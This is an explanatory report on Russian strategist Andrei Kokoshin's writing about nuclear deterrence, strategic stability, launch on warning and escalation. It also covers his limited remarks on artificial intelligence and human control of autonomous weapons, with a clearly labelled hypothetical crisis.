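# Andrei Kokoshin on artificial intelligence, strategic stability and nuclear deterrence

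## Who is Andrei Kokoshin, and where has he written about artificial intelligence?

Andrei Afanasyevich Kokoshin, born in Moscow in 1945, is a Russian political scientist, military theorist and former official. He is a full member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, and for six months in 1998 he was secretary of the Security Council, which advises Russia's president on defence and security. He has worked on nuclear deterrence since the 1980s. Far less of his work deals with artificial intelligence, which he discusses in a three-page paper, a paragraph in a longer article and some passing remarks.

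*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes a growing number of studies on the risks that AI may pose to relations between nuclear powers, including miscalculation by machines and the speed of AI-enabled warfare. Kokoshin came to the subject from the nuclear side and uses the vocabulary of nuclear strategy.

### The vocabulary of nuclear strategy

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the other side expect unacceptable harm in return. Nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that would survive an attack. A first strike is the use of nuclear weapons before an opponent uses its own. If it would destroy nearly all of the opponent's missiles, submarines and bomber bases, the attacker would escape retaliation, which makes striking first tempting in a severe enough crisis. Striking first is suicidal if enough of those forces would survive to devastate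 the attacker. Strategic stability is a state of relations between nuclear powers in which none has an incentive to strike first.

Moscow and Washington agreed on roughly that meaning in 1990. Pavel Zolotarev (2017), in *Strategic Stability Revisited*, explains that stability rested on both sides' understanding that retaliation was inevitable and would cause unacceptable damage. Savelyev (2023), in *Nuclear Deterrence, Strategic Stability, Missile Defense*, traces the idea to theoretical studies that began in the late 1940s, mainly in the United States, and treats stability as a direct product of deterrence. Governments still disagree about the term. The chapter *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) compares national interpretations without judging which is correct, and quotes the Russian arms-control scholar Alexey Arbatov's complaint that few concepts are abused more than strategic stability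 and deterrence.

In *Political-Military and Military-Strategic Problems of Russia's National Security and International Security*, Kokoshin (2013) defines stability much as a physicist might. He treats the nuclear powers and their forces as one "supersystem" with a barrier inside it. On one side of the barrier, the powers deal with each other as states do in peacetime; on the other, they follow a military logic that leads to nuclear war. Stability is the height of the barrier, meaning how large an outside shock the system can absorb before it crosses to the war side. He distinguishes stability from balance, a term he uses for quantities. Two countries with equal arsenals, each kept in a few exposed silos, would be in balance but highly unstable, because whoever fired first would win.

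An early-warning system consists of the satellites, radars and command posts that detect a missile attack. A government that trusts its warning can respond before most of the incoming warheads land, but if it misreads the warning, it may respond to an attack that is not happening. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, counts a launch after a false alarm or a misinterpreted signal among the serious risks of the Russian and American arsenals. Command and control covers the people, procedures and communications through which forces receive and carry out orders. Decision-support software gathers and assesses information or proposes options, but leaves the choice to a person. Kokoshin lists decision support among the traditional tasks of AI, which also include image recognition and text processing.

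### From radio electronics to the Security Council

Kokoshin worked as a turner in the Yakovlev aircraft design bureau, then studied engineering at the Bauman technical institute in Moscow. He graduated in 1969, specialising in radio-electronic devices. His higher degree is in history. By the 1980s he was deputy director of the Academy of Sciences' Institute for US and Canadian Studies and among the experts the Soviet government consulted on disarmament treaties.

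Kokoshin made his name with work on a reply to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's 1983 plan for a defence against ballistic missiles, part of it in space. Soviet planners thought such a shield threatened deterrence, because an attacker who could stop the surviving missiles would have much less to fear from retaliation. A group of scientists under the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy, worked out what became known as the "asymmetric response", a set of measures that would undermine the American system and be cheaper than building a similar one. In December 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to ‘Star Wars’*, Velikhov told reporters that his country would not join in such "adventures" and that Soviet scientists were developing countermeasures twice as cost-effective as SDI.

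Kokoshin was one of Velikhov's main collaborators, and the two of them edited a book on space weapons with the space scientist Roald Sagdeev, published in Moscow in 1986. In the 2013 book, Kokoshin still holds that a military balance does not require equal numbers of warheads or equal megatonnage, because the destructive power of nuclear weapons evens out such differences up to a point. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig uses official Soviet documents and finds that SDI seriously concerned Moscow but was not decisive in moving arms control forward.

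Kokoshin was first deputy minister of defence of the new Russian state from April 1992 to August 1997, a period of collapsing budgets. The ministry drew up Russia's first state armaments programme under his direction, and the government approved it in 1996. He then spent some months as secretary of the Defence Council, a separate presidential body, before moving to the Security Council in March 1998.

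He had left the post by September, but his short tenure matters for everything he has written on deterrence since. In July 1998 the Security Council took the basic decisions on the future of Russia's nuclear forces, and Kokoshin writes in *Strategic Nuclear and Non-Nuclear Deterrence in Russia's National Security Policy* (2024) that he helped prepare them. The decisions kept all three legs of the strategic forces (land-based missiles, submarines and aircraft) and the shorter-range nuclear weapons, and provided for developing the early-warning system.

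Kokoshin then sat in the State Duma from 2000 to 2011 and was dean of the Faculty of World Politics at Moscow State University from 2003 to 2019. He heads the faculty's department of international security and directs the Institute for Advanced Strategic Studies at the Higher School of Economics. In November 2022 he became a deputy president of the Academy of Sciences.

### The laboratory of AI and mathematical modelling

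In the 1980s Kokoshin supervised a laboratory of artificial intelligence and mathematical modelling that Velikhov had set up at the Institute for US and Canadian Studies. Its staff built computer models of strategic stability, which the institute soon handed to the General Staff of the Soviet armed forces for further use. Cold War models of this kind usually took the two arsenals as given, assumed a first strike by one side, and counted what the other would have left to retaliate with. Analysts used them to see which changes, such as a new missile or a partial defence, would make striking first look attractive.

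The story deserves some caution because it comes from a newspaper article by Vladimir Zolotarev and V. Potapov, two retired generals who have worked with Kokoshin, published in October 2020, the week he turned 75. The preface to the 2013 book lends some support, saying that he produced important studies of strategic stability in the 1980s at various levels of secrecy. But Potapov signed that preface too, so it is hardly independent evidence. It is easy to believe that the laboratory existed and built such models, but establishing what the General Staff did with them would require archival research.

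In the Soviet Union of the 1980s, "artificial intelligence" had little to do with programs that learn from large quantities of data, so the laboratory's name does not make Kokoshin an early student of AI in today's sense. According to *Soviet scientific programme on AI*, a history of the field, its leading figures thought of AI as control systems for tasks too complex to formalise completely, which required new ways of modelling real situations. A laboratory that modelled the nuclear balance fits that conception well. Germogen Pospelov, one of those leading figures, told the Academy in 1986 that AI in the literal sense "does not exist and will not exist", but argued in the same speech for developing it.

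During the SDI years, Kokoshin wrote a paper with Viktor Sergeev and Alexei Vasiliev on the battle-management system that a layered space-based missile defence would need. Its computers would have to track targets and direct weapons within minutes. The paper has sections on the system's vulnerability, on finding mistakes in its software, and on how far to delegate responsibility, presumably to the machines. People now ask much the same questions about AI in military command.

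### The publications

Most of Kokoshin's work on deterrence is in Russian, but Harvard's Belfer Center has published two of his papers in English. *Reflections on the Cuban Missile Crisis in the Context of Strategic Stability* draws lessons for crisis management from the events of 1962. *Ensuring Strategic Stability in the Past and Present* (2011) is broader and covers threats to the nuclear order. In its foreword, Graham Allison, then the centre's director, lists several of these threats: missile defences, the disabling of early-warning, targeting or navigation systems, and research breakthroughs that devalue existing nuclear weapons. AI is not on Allison's list, though it could easily fall under the last heading. AI is also absent from the eight chapter titles of the 2013 book, which had a print run of 600 copies. The titles range from intelligence and strategic decisions to the German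 attack of June 1941.

Kokoshin then gave more attention to forecasting and new technology. In *Political-Military and Scientific-Technical Forecasting* (2014), Veselov, Potapov and Fisenko reviewed his book on how to make forecasts for national security. The next year Kokoshin, Potapov and Yuri Baluevsky, a former chief of the General Staff, published an article on how the latest weapons and technologies affect the art of war. It appeared in Series 25 of Moscow University's journal, which covers international relations and world politics.

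*Voprosy prikladnoi teorii voiny* ("Questions of the Applied Theory of War") is the most ambitious of the later books. Some lists date it to 2018, but the imprint date is 2019. Vladimir Zolotarev's review, *War Through an Interdisciplinary Lens* (2018), summarises its nine chapters, including one on technology and one on strategic culture and deterrence. The last chapter covers war as a problem of management, and in it Kokoshin sketches a working version of an escalation "ladder". Zolotarev mentions AI in only half a sentence, as one basis for new military equipment.

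Kokoshin's only text devoted entirely to AI is a three-page paper from a general meeting of the Academy of Sciences, which the Academy's journal published in 2019. The paper grew out of a research project on Russia's official science and technology priorities, and it reads like a list of uses for AI in policing, disaster response, cybersecurity and the armed forces, with short comments. Nuclear weapons come up once, when Kokoshin mentions the hypothesis that AI could change warfare as much as combat aircraft or even the atomic bomb did. He adds that the hypothesis needs careful study.

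Kokoshin (2020) returned to the subject in *On Some Methodological Issues of the Study of Wars*, an article in *Voprosy Filosofii*, a leading Russian philosophy journal. In its thirteen pages he mainly argues for studying war through history, politics and sociology. He discusses AI in one paragraph, on its possibly revolutionary role and the difficulty people may have controlling autonomous weapons, and mentions it again in a later sentence about cyber and information warfare. In 2021 he and several co-authors published a book on escalation and de-escalation.

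Kokoshin's 2024 article, also in the Series 25 journal, is a full statement of his views on deterrence. In it he says that strategic stability has acquired new dimensions, and he names two, military activity in space and in cyberspace. He doesn't mention AI in that sentence, although he had been writing about its military uses for at least five years. The omission suggests that he did not yet count AI as a nuclear problem in its own right, or that he regarded it as part of the cyber problem, but the article gives no reason to prefer either reading.

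### What kind of authority he has

The later works are conceptual essays in which Kokoshin defines terms, compares other authorities' views, and draws conclusions for policy. The 2020 article draws mostly on military thinkers, including several Soviet writers of the 1920s, and its paragraph on AI relies on two foreign publications from 2017 and 2018. Neither that article nor the Academy paper contains an experiment, a simulation, model results from the laboratory, or a technical description of an AI system.

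Kokoshin's career gives some of this writing more weight than an outside scholar's would have. He has received intelligence reports that he had to act on, and he has watched a government settle its nuclear policy. When he writes that leaders mostly make military decisions without complete information, and that experience and institutional memory have to fill the gap, he is describing something he lived through. His account is useful evidence of how leaders would use a decision-support system, but not of what Russia's military software can do today. He left executive office in 1998, long before the current wave of AI, and what he says about the technology comes from open literature.

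The 2024 article describes how Russia carried out decisions that Kokoshin himself had helped to prepare. It presents the country's deterrence policy as defensive, in line with the official documents it quotes. Much of the Russian commentary on his books comes from people with ties to him. Potapov has co-written with him, reviewed his work and written a preface for him. Zolotarev works at the faculty where Kokoshin was dean, and both men's reviews appeared in the university's journal. Allison, whose foreword is more of an outside view, recommends the 2011 paper for its account of the reasoning behind Russia's response to American missile defence.

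## How does nuclear deterrence work in Kokoshin's account?

In Kokoshin's account, deterrence should prevent an attack on Russia, above all a nuclear or large conventional one. It should also compel an opponent to behave in a certain way and give up steps that would worsen a confrontation. In the 2024 article, Kokoshin groups nuclear and non-nuclear deterrence as deterrence by force, and wants diplomacy, economic measures and psychological influence to supplement it.

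English-language writers often call the compelling part "compellence" and distinguish it from deterrence. Russian military authors tend to combine the two, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Evolving Russian Concept of Strategic Deterrence*. Kokoshin's description of the Russian policy as defensive is plausible as long as the opponent only has to give up an attack or preparations for one. But he doesn't define which steps aggravate a crisis, and the two governments involved seldom agree on which of them is doing so.

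### How much retaliation is enough?

Kokoshin admits that nobody has a scientific measure of unacceptable damage, and thinks that finding even rough limits would take serious work by several disciplines, including the social sciences. He prefers a term from Russia's 2010 military doctrine, "preset damage" to an aggressor in any circumstances, which at least gives planners a set level to aim at. He would include the medical and climatic after-effects of nuclear explosions in that damage. But deterrence depends on how the opponent's leaders judge the damage, which Kokoshin considers a question of group and individual psychology that is very hard to answer.

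To work out what forces Russia needs, he borrows three quantities from the nuclear-weapons scientist Yuri Trutnev:

- the total yield of the weapons, which must be enough to cause unacceptable damage
- the share of the retaliatory forces that survives the opponent's first strike
- the share of those survivors that gets through the opponent's missile, space and air defences

Kokoshin gives no formula, but the number of warheads that arrive is the total multiplied by the share that survive an attack and the share of survivors that penetrate the defences. In an invented example, a country has 1,000 warheads, 30% survive an attack, and 80% of the survivors penetrate the defences, so 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 240 arrive. In practice the two shares are also linked, because a defence that 1,000 warheads would overwhelm might stop many of the 300 that survive.

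### Launch on warning

A retaliatory strike uses the weapons that survive an attack. With launch on warning, most of the missiles escape destruction because they are launched before the attack arrives. Kokoshin thinks it obvious that this sharply increases the damage Russia could do. He wants the threat of launch on warning to further deter anyone considering a disarming strike, or a "decapitating" strike on leaders and command posts.

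Alexey Arbatov gives the timing in *Nuclear Doctrine and Strategic Stability*, an essay for the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC). Satellites detect a launch within about a minute and a half, and ground radars confirm the attack within 10 to 15 minutes. An American land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and a submarine's missile about 20. After confirmation, Russia therefore has 15 to 20 minutes to decide, send the order and launch if the missile is land-based, and 5 to 10 if it came from a submarine. The retired major general Dvorkin (2015) explains in *Stabilizing Decisions* that the radars are essential because Russia's older satellites could show where missiles came from but not where they were going. Podvig is more pessimistic, putting the flight time from submarines near Russia at 15 minutes or even less.

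Kokoshin cites a 2020 Russian work on missile and space defence that measures the value of early warning as the number of warheads in a launch-on-warning strike minus the number in a retaliatory strike. In the invented example, 300 of the 1,000 warheads survive an attack. If 900 could be launched on warning, early warning adds 900 − 300 = 600 warheads.

This subtraction assumes that the attack is real. The same posture looks very different when the alarm is false:

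| | The attack is real | The alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | 900 warheads launched in reply | 900 warheads launched at a country that had not attacked |
| Wait | 300 warheads left for a reply | Nothing launched, 1,000 warheads left |

Nobody can recall missiles after launch. A government that launched on a false alarm would have started a nuclear war against an opponent whose forces were all intact and whose sensors would be showing a real attack.

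Even a very good warning system has this problem, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system produces a convincing false alarm once in a thousand years, and that in calm times the chance of a real attack is one in ten thousand per year. False alarms then outnumber real ones by ten to one, so leaders who see an alarm should give it about a 9% chance of being real. If, in a severe crisis, they put the chance of an attack in the coming week at 1%, they should be more than 99% sure that an alarm from the same system is real. If they reached that 1% by overestimating the opponent's hostility, they will be just as sure, but the alarm may well be false.

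Dvorkin likewise thinks the risk is greatest in a crisis. He expects sensible leaders to hold back in calm conditions, but not necessarily when they have only minutes to decide under stress. Podvig thinks the Soviet Union coped with its short warning times by assuming that an attack would come only in a crisis, after it had dispersed its mobile launchers and moved its leaders to protected command posts. He expects a strong peacetime bias against launching on sensor evidence.

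In his 2013 book, Kokoshin lists four sources of accidental nuclear war: technical errors in early-warning and nuclear control systems, badly organised flows of information to decision-makers, people misinterpreting the data they receive, and mistakes or breakdowns by people who are tired or ill. He considers combinations of these the most dangerous, and recommends regular drills that include the head of state. The 2024 article doesn't repeat the list, and the only safeguard it proposes against a false alarm is reliable warning.

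### What Kokoshin asks of early warning

Kokoshin wants guaranteed, trustworthy information about an aggressor's actions in any conditions, along with strategic and operational intelligence. Russia has struggled to maintain even basic satellite coverage. According to Dvorkin, it had no working early-warning satellites left after 2014. *Early warning*, a page kept by the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, lists four newer satellites that may have been operational in January 2026. Four are probably enough to watch all the likely launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably take ten.

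Better early-warning equipment might not reduce the danger. Podvig argued in 2006 that operators who distrust a poor system will question its alarms, and that an upgrade would restore their confidence even if false alarms were just as common. He grants that in a crisis early warning can reassure a government that it is not under attack, but he considers this benefit marginal.

Russia's nuclear policy, revised in November 2024, also allows the country's leaders to consider a nuclear response to reliable information about a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross the border. In the RIAC essay, Arbatov wonders where such information would come from, since Russia's early-warning satellites and radars don't detect these weapons as they do ballistic missiles. Kokoshin cites the revised policy but doesn't discuss this problem.

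Kokoshin does look for ways to give the supreme command more time to decide on a response. One is the missile defence around Moscow, which should keep the main government and military command facilities working through a limited strike. The idea seems to be that leaders could wait longer if interceptors stopped the first few warheads. According to *Early warning*, the system has 68 short-range interceptors at five sites and no longer has its 32 long-range ones. Dvorkin wrote in 2015 that Russia had no tested, working system for intercepting intermediate-range or intercontinental missiles. At best, 68 interceptors might help against a handful of warheads, but they would be of little use against hundreds.

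### Does Russia need launch on warning?

Kokoshin also writes that improvements over the previous 10 to 12 years have made a disarming strike on Russia pointless. Mobile missiles are hard to find, silos withstand stronger blasts, and submarines are quieter. Russia tracks the opponent's reconnaissance satellites, so it can hide or move its mobile launchers in time. All its long-range ballistic missiles carry equipment for getting through defences, and he expects them to overcome any existing or future American system even in the worst conditions.

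If that is right, it is unclear what launch on warning adds. Dvorkin also believes that Russia's forces would survive, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that because both countries have forces that guarantee a second strike, their presidents could jointly give up launch on warning without weakening deterrence, even though neither could at first verify the other's promise. Arbatov, too, holds that the present balance makes a first strike suicidal.

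One possible reply is that missiles may survive an attack that kills the people authorized to launch them, and launch on warning lets those people give the order while they still can. Another is that the missiles could become less survivable. *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes long-standing Russian concern about what American capabilities, including long-range precision strike, could do to Russia's nuclear forces. Podvig also points out that having the option to launch on warning can reduce the temptation to strike first, since a government with vulnerable missiles need not fire them before an attack begins.

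Kokoshin's two claims also overlap. One reason he gives for why a disarming strike is pointless is that silo-based missiles can launch within tens of seconds. That readiness saves a missile only if it launches before the incoming warhead arrives, so part of the survivability he describes already depends on launch on warning. Without it, Russia would have its submarines, its mobile missiles and any silo-based missiles that survived the strike. Nobody can say exactly whether that is enough, because there is no agreed measure of unacceptable damage. But in the invented example, 240 warheads would still arrive, enough to devastate any country. Launch on warning would raise that to 720, but it is hard to imagine a leader who would be deterred only by the larger number.

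The best argument for launch on warning is therefore that it insures against decapitation. It looks much less valuable as a way of adding warheads, which is all the cited measure counts. Better-protected command posts and communications would give some of the same insurance against decapitation without forcing anyone to decide in minutes.

### Deterrence without nuclear weapons

In a 2003 book, Kokoshin proposed "pre-nuclear" deterrence, a convincing threat to strike with accurate long-range missiles carrying conventional warheads. The technical basis for the idea dates from the early 1980s, when some specialists noticed that greater accuracy and power were bringing conventional weapons close to small nuclear ones. The Russian government wrote non-nuclear deterrence into its military doctrine in 2014.

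The threat would extend beyond the forces directly engaged against Russia to other valuable targets. Planners would choose these for their importance to the opponent's security rather than their price. Kokoshin would present the threat politically as a last warning before the selective use of fairly low-yield nuclear weapons, so it supplements the nuclear threat rather than replacing it. Arbatov describes Russia's strike on Ukraine with the Oreshnik missile on 21 November 2024 as the first combat use of a strategic weapon with a non-nuclear payload. He also counts weapons that can carry nuclear or non-nuclear warheads among the developments that erode strategic stability.

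Kokoshin considers non-nuclear deterrence in many respects much harder to achieve than nuclear deterrence. Planners would have to work through many political, military and even tactical scenarios, and he wants carefully prepared computer modelling to help them. That makes sense, because a conventional strike works only if it hits the right target at the right moment and the opponent backs down instead of retaliating.

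Non-nuclear deterrence depends even more than nuclear deterrence on reconnaissance, targeting and navigation systems, including GLONASS, Russia's satellite navigation system. Much of this equipment also has civilian uses. Kokoshin called for developing this infrastructure ahead of the weapons in the abstract of his 2014 article *Strategic Nuclear and Nonnuclear Deterrence*. An opponent who could blind the reconnaissance satellites or jam the navigation signals would weaken the threat without destroying any missiles.

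### Strategic gestures

Because deterrence depends on what the other side believes, Kokoshin wants Russia to make "strategic gestures", a term he takes from the military theorist Alexander Svechin. His examples include nuclear exercises, missile tests, bomber flights in particular areas, and showing that submarines can operate where they are hard to hunt. Together, these gestures should give a professional observer on the other side the picture Russia wants, and they should rest mainly on real technical results. Planners need to know how the opponent makes decisions and what its leaders are like. Kokoshin also wants an assessment of how each gesture would affect strategic stability, globally and in the region concerned.

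These conditions are sensible but hard to meet. According to the Arms Control Association's article, Russian aircraft flew close to foreign vessels during the 2014 crisis over Ukraine, risking an accident. *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*, in a Columbia University journal, describes a case from October 2025, when Russia had tested nuclear-powered weapons. President Trump apparently took the tests for nuclear explosions and announced that he was ordering the Pentagon to resume nuclear testing. The Kremlin's spokesman had to explain that only the engines were nuclear. Kokoshin's professional observer would probably have known the difference, but a president may react before professionals have explained it.

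### China, space and cyberspace

Kokoshin expects China to complicate nuclear deterrence. It has added nuclear-armed submarines to its land-based missiles, and he thinks it is close to having a modern air component with an intercontinental bomber. He cites estimates that China's strategic forces could reach the present American and Russian level within the decade. He says this would create a "radically different" military and political situation. He calls the consequences for strategic stability hard to predict and doesn't try to work them out.

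Deterrence among three powers is difficult partly because they cannot each match the other two combined unless all of them have no weapons, whereas two powers can have equal arsenals. Kokoshin has never thought that deterrence requires equal numbers, so for him the harder question would be whether forces that could survive a strike by one opponent could also survive a strike by two. They might not. Arbatov adds that the United States can retarget all its strategic weapons from China to Russia and back, which gives Moscow reason to worry about an American build-up even when Washington justifies it by pointing to China.

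Kokoshin names space and cyberspace as the two new dimensions of stability, and both could affect early warning. Arbatov worries about weapons that could destroy early-warning satellites, and Dvorkin warns in a Carnegie Endowment (2015) article that cyberwarfare has increased the potential for false alerts. In the invented example, an attacker who disabled the warning system would take away the 600 extra warheads, while an intruder who planted a convincing false signal could trigger the launch of 900. Kokoshin does not include AI among the new dimensions or mention it in his passages on early warning and computer modelling.

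## What does Kokoshin say artificial intelligence changes in war and command?

Kokoshin discusses AI in four sentences of his 2020 article. He writes that it could play a huge, almost revolutionary role in civilian and military life. The technology has developed in waves since at least the late 1950s, and the current "third wave" has again brought very optimistic forecasts, including some of a revolution in military affairs. But he also warns that AI could create enormous problems for reliable human control over weapons, particularly fully autonomous reconnaissance-strike systems. A reconnaissance-strike system uses sensors to find targets and weapons to hit them, and a fully autonomous one would do both without a person choosing each target.

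Kokoshin cites earlier work for all of these claims: a 2017 study from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies for the forecasts, and Nathan Leys's 2018 article on autonomous weapons in international crises for the warning about control. He cites all 26 pages of Leys's article and adds no argument of his own, so it is hard to tell which of Leys's reasons persuaded him. The journal received his manuscript in April 2019, more than three years before the release of ChatGPT, so he almost certainly did not have today's language models in mind.

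Kokoshin probably expects less change than the word "revolution" suggests. His word "again" is a reminder that earlier waves also prompted optimistic forecasts. Elsewhere in the article he quotes with approval General Makhmut Gareev's observation that people often declare the old art of war dead after a big war, but the next conflict preserves much of it. Kokoshin is similarly wary of "hybrid war", the mixing of limited force with political, economic and information pressure. Mehdiyeva (2022), reviewing his book on the applied theory of war in *The Problems of the Applied Theory of War*, writes that he doubts hybrid war is new or revolutionary, though he accepts that cyber operations are a significant addition to it.

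### What would reliable control require?

Kokoshin doesn't say what he means by reliable control. It could mean that a person approves every strike, that a person can stop a strike, or only that a commander sets the area and types of target beforehand. In a fast battle there may not be enough time for approval, and a stop order needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam. Limits set beforehand avoid both problems, but they work only if the commander has foreseen the circumstances.

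Kokoshin's views on military theory give some reason to doubt that commanders can anticipate every condition an autonomous weapon will meet. Like Alexander Toporkov, a Soviet theorist of the 1920s, he is hostile to "abstract rationalism", meaning theories of war cut off from their historical and political setting. Toporkov pointed out that a strategist never knows whether he has taken every condition into account, and that a condition he missed might overturn the whole plan. Anyone writing rules for an autonomous weapon faces the same difficulty, although Kokoshin doesn't draw that conclusion himself.

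His book on the applied theory of war also describes a problem of control within the Russian forces. Political leaders who try to keep a conflict inside a rigid framework may stifle the initiative of officers in the field, who are already afraid of their superiors. An autonomous weapon that picks its own targets would not depend on a fearful officer's initiative, but it could break the political limits the framework was meant to enforce faster than an over-eager officer could.

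### Civilian technology and cyberattacks

Just before the passage on AI, Kokoshin writes that most civilian technologies now develop faster than specialised military ones. Mass use also makes them much cheaper, so many countries borrow from the civilian economy when they design weapons, above all in information and communications technology. He doesn't explicitly apply this point to AI, but it applies there too. A military lead in AI would be hard to keep, because rivals can buy much of the same technology. Armies would also be using software whose designers may never have tested it against an enemy trying to deceive it.

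Kokoshin worries about cyber weapons partly because so many people can use them. They are often cheaper than other means of doing the same damage, and he expects even small states, criminals and terrorists to use them on a large scale. Citing a RAND paper, he adds that cyber operations are more likely than conventional weapons to cause unintended damage, and that a government may decide to retaliate without knowing exactly where an attack came from.

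Several of these points come from *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a 2017 Harvard study by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan. Kokoshin took claims about cyberspace from a study of AI, which slightly supports the idea that he sees AI as part of the cyber problem.

Kokoshin also borrows a distinction between cyberwar and information war from the weapons scientist Vasily Burenok and his colleagues. Cyberwar uses program code to destroy, disrupt or take over physical systems, while information war uses content to change what people think. Kokoshin adds that AI can serve both. This suggests two separate dangers for nuclear command, though he doesn't state them explicitly. An attacker could corrupt the data from a radar, or leave the radar untouched and deceive the people who interpret its data.

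### The fog of war

According to anonymous study notes on the website Knowt, Kokoshin believes that AI should give leaders a high awareness of the political, military and tactical situation and so reduce Clausewitz's "fog of war", even during active cyberwarfare. This fog is the uncertainty of people in a war about what is happening around them. The notes summarise the European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), a bibliography by the researcher Oleg Shakirov, but don't cite the text in which Kokoshin wrote this. The claim is therefore third-hand and may omit conditions he attached to it.

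His views on the fog of war are better documented and less hopeful. Mehdiyeva reports that in the book on the applied theory of war, he agrees with Clausewitz that the unknown covers three quarters of military action. He pairs the fog with "friction", Clausewitz's word for whatever makes easy things difficult in war. Danger, stress and exhaustion all cause friction, and they make one another worse. A war machine consists of individuals who each experience friction, so it is less simple than it may look.

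If the reported claim is accurate, AI would help with the fog of war but leave much of the friction, such as commanders' fatigue. Even its help with the fog is uncertain. In Zolotarev's summary of the book, Kokoshin treats war as the sphere of the unreliable as well as the uncertain. More data will not help leaders who cannot tell which of it is false. Drawing on the war in Ukraine, Kunertova and Herzog (2024) similarly conclude in *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies Transform, but Do Not Lift, the Fog of War* that new technologies have changed the fog without removing it.

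### How a crisis becomes a nuclear war

Kokoshin thinks nuclear war may begin without anyone making a considered decision to start it. In the 2020 article, he writes that it can grow out of a confrontation between states under the influence of irrational factors, a point he takes from his 2015 article with Baluevsky and Potapov. He uses this point to answer an old question about whether nuclear war fits Clausewitz's description of war as the continuation of policy by other means. Kokoshin says that it can, but that the policy it continues is irrational.

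The irrational factors matter so much because few people make the decisions. Kokoshin agrees with the military historian Sergei Mikhalev that responsibility usually lies with a very narrow circle of statesmen, politicians and commanders, and that the supreme leader's will is sometimes decisive. In his book on the applied theory of war, Kokoshin adds that leaders' personalities and "absurd accidents" can also influence decisions. He also discusses the leader whose opponent has just raised the stakes, and who must either lose face by backing down or risk catastrophe by escalating.

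This is in tension with his view that deterrence works only if the same leaders, in the same crisis, weigh the harm they would suffer. The two views are compatible if irrational pressure is strong only occasionally, but deterrence would then be least reliable in severe crises, when governments most need it.

In the same book Kokoshin cut the 44 rungs of the American strategist Herman Kahn's escalation ladder to ten. In 2021 he expanded his own version to 17 with Baluevsky, Viktor Esin, a former senior officer of the missile forces, and Alexander Shlyakhturov, a former head of military intelligence. Reach (2022), in *Escalation and Deescalation of Crises, Armed Conflicts, and Wars*, reviewed the new version for the NATO Defense College and translated all the rungs. These are the ones that bear most on command, warning and accidents:

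| Rung | What happens |
|---|---|
| 5 | A provocation or incident between great powers, intended or not, causes deaths |
| 6 | Local conventional war, with cyber operations only against the conventional forces taking part |
| 8 | Limited conventional war with attacks on spacecraft, but not on early-warning satellites |
| 10 | Large conventional war, with cyber operations to disrupt the other side's government and destroy important civilian infrastructure |
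| 12 | One or more sides use nuclear weapons as a means of direct pressure, without firing them |
| 13 | Conventional weapons destroy a great power's missile submarine, intentionally or not, and possibly by the act of an unidentified third party |
| 14 | A nuclear explosion in an empty area, as a demonstration |

None of the 17 rungs includes AI or an attack on early warning. The authors rule out such an attack on rungs 6 and 8 but don't say when it would become likely. They may think it would lead straight to a nuclear crisis, since they write that a nuclear conflict can arise abruptly, without passing through the lower stages.

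The ladder is therefore a poor guide to how fast a conflict will escalate, and the authors doubt that escalation could be stopped on the upper rungs. They say many experts believe that a regional war between great powers would be extremely hard to contain, because neither side would want to admit defeat. They also seriously doubt that a nuclear war could be kept limited.

Kokoshin and his co-authors worry that a few seemingly small events could coincide and cause a war that nobody wanted. They recommend constant contact between the two sides' professional officers, from the chiefs of staff down. In the 2024 article, Kokoshin says that diplomats and other politicians must work with soldiers to manage escalation and keep a conflict from becoming unmanageable. He wants escalation management written into Russia's defence plan.

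But Kokoshin says the plan should also include measured displays of force. He wants deterrence to prevent the opponent from gaining "escalation dominance", the ability to escalate to a level the other side cannot match. If both governments follow this advice, each will answer the other's display with one of its own, and Kokoshin doesn't explain how they would know when to stop.

### An invented crisis

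Kokoshin hasn't combined these ideas into an account of AI in a nuclear crisis. Neither the 2020 article nor the 2024 one discusses AI in early warning or nuclear command, or its effect on the speed of decisions, and Reach and Mehdiyeva report no such discussion in the books they review. His closest work is a paper from the SDI years on battle-management computers. The crisis below is hypothetical, and only some of its steps come from his work.

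Suppose Russia is fighting a local conventional war against a country that a nuclear power supports. Russian technicians find hostile code in the network of a base whose missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. So far the example follows Kokoshin closely. The 2021 book reports that many experts believe nobody can distinguish a cyber operation against shorter-range nuclear weapons from one against conventional weapons on similar launchers. Reach notes that the book doesn't explain how such an operation could lead to escalation. The code might also have come from a third country or a criminal group, and the 2020 article warns that a country might retaliate without knowing who was responsible.

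The role AI would play next is an inference. The General Staff might have decision-support software that compares satellite pictures, intercepted messages and reports from bases. If it finds the nuclear power's bombers at their usual airfields and nothing odd about its submarines, the hostile code looks more like espionage than the start of an attack. The president can then wait and have someone telephone the other side. This would be the most favourable case for the fog-of-war claim.

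The same software could make things worse if some of its data were false. Suppose the leaders initially put the chance of an imminent disarming strike at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Two alarming reports then arrive, each 20 times as likely to appear if a strike is coming as if it isn't. If the reports are independent, they multiply the odds by 20 × 20 = 400, and the chance of a strike rises to about 80%. If both repeat the same intercepted message, the second adds nothing and the chance is about 17%, but software that missed the common origin would still report 80%. If the opponent or someone else had planted the message, it would be no evidence of a strike, and the right figure would still be around 1%. Kokoshin says that AI can serve both cyberwar and information war, but the effect on a warning estimate is an inference.

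An autonomous underwater drone could mistake a Russian missile submarine for an ordinary submarine and sink it. Kokoshin's escalation ladder includes the accidental loss of a missile submarine at rung 13, and he warned in 2020 about the failure of human control, but he hasn't connected the two. Reach wonders whether rung 13 was meant to cover an unmanned submersible, but finds its reference to a third party unclear.

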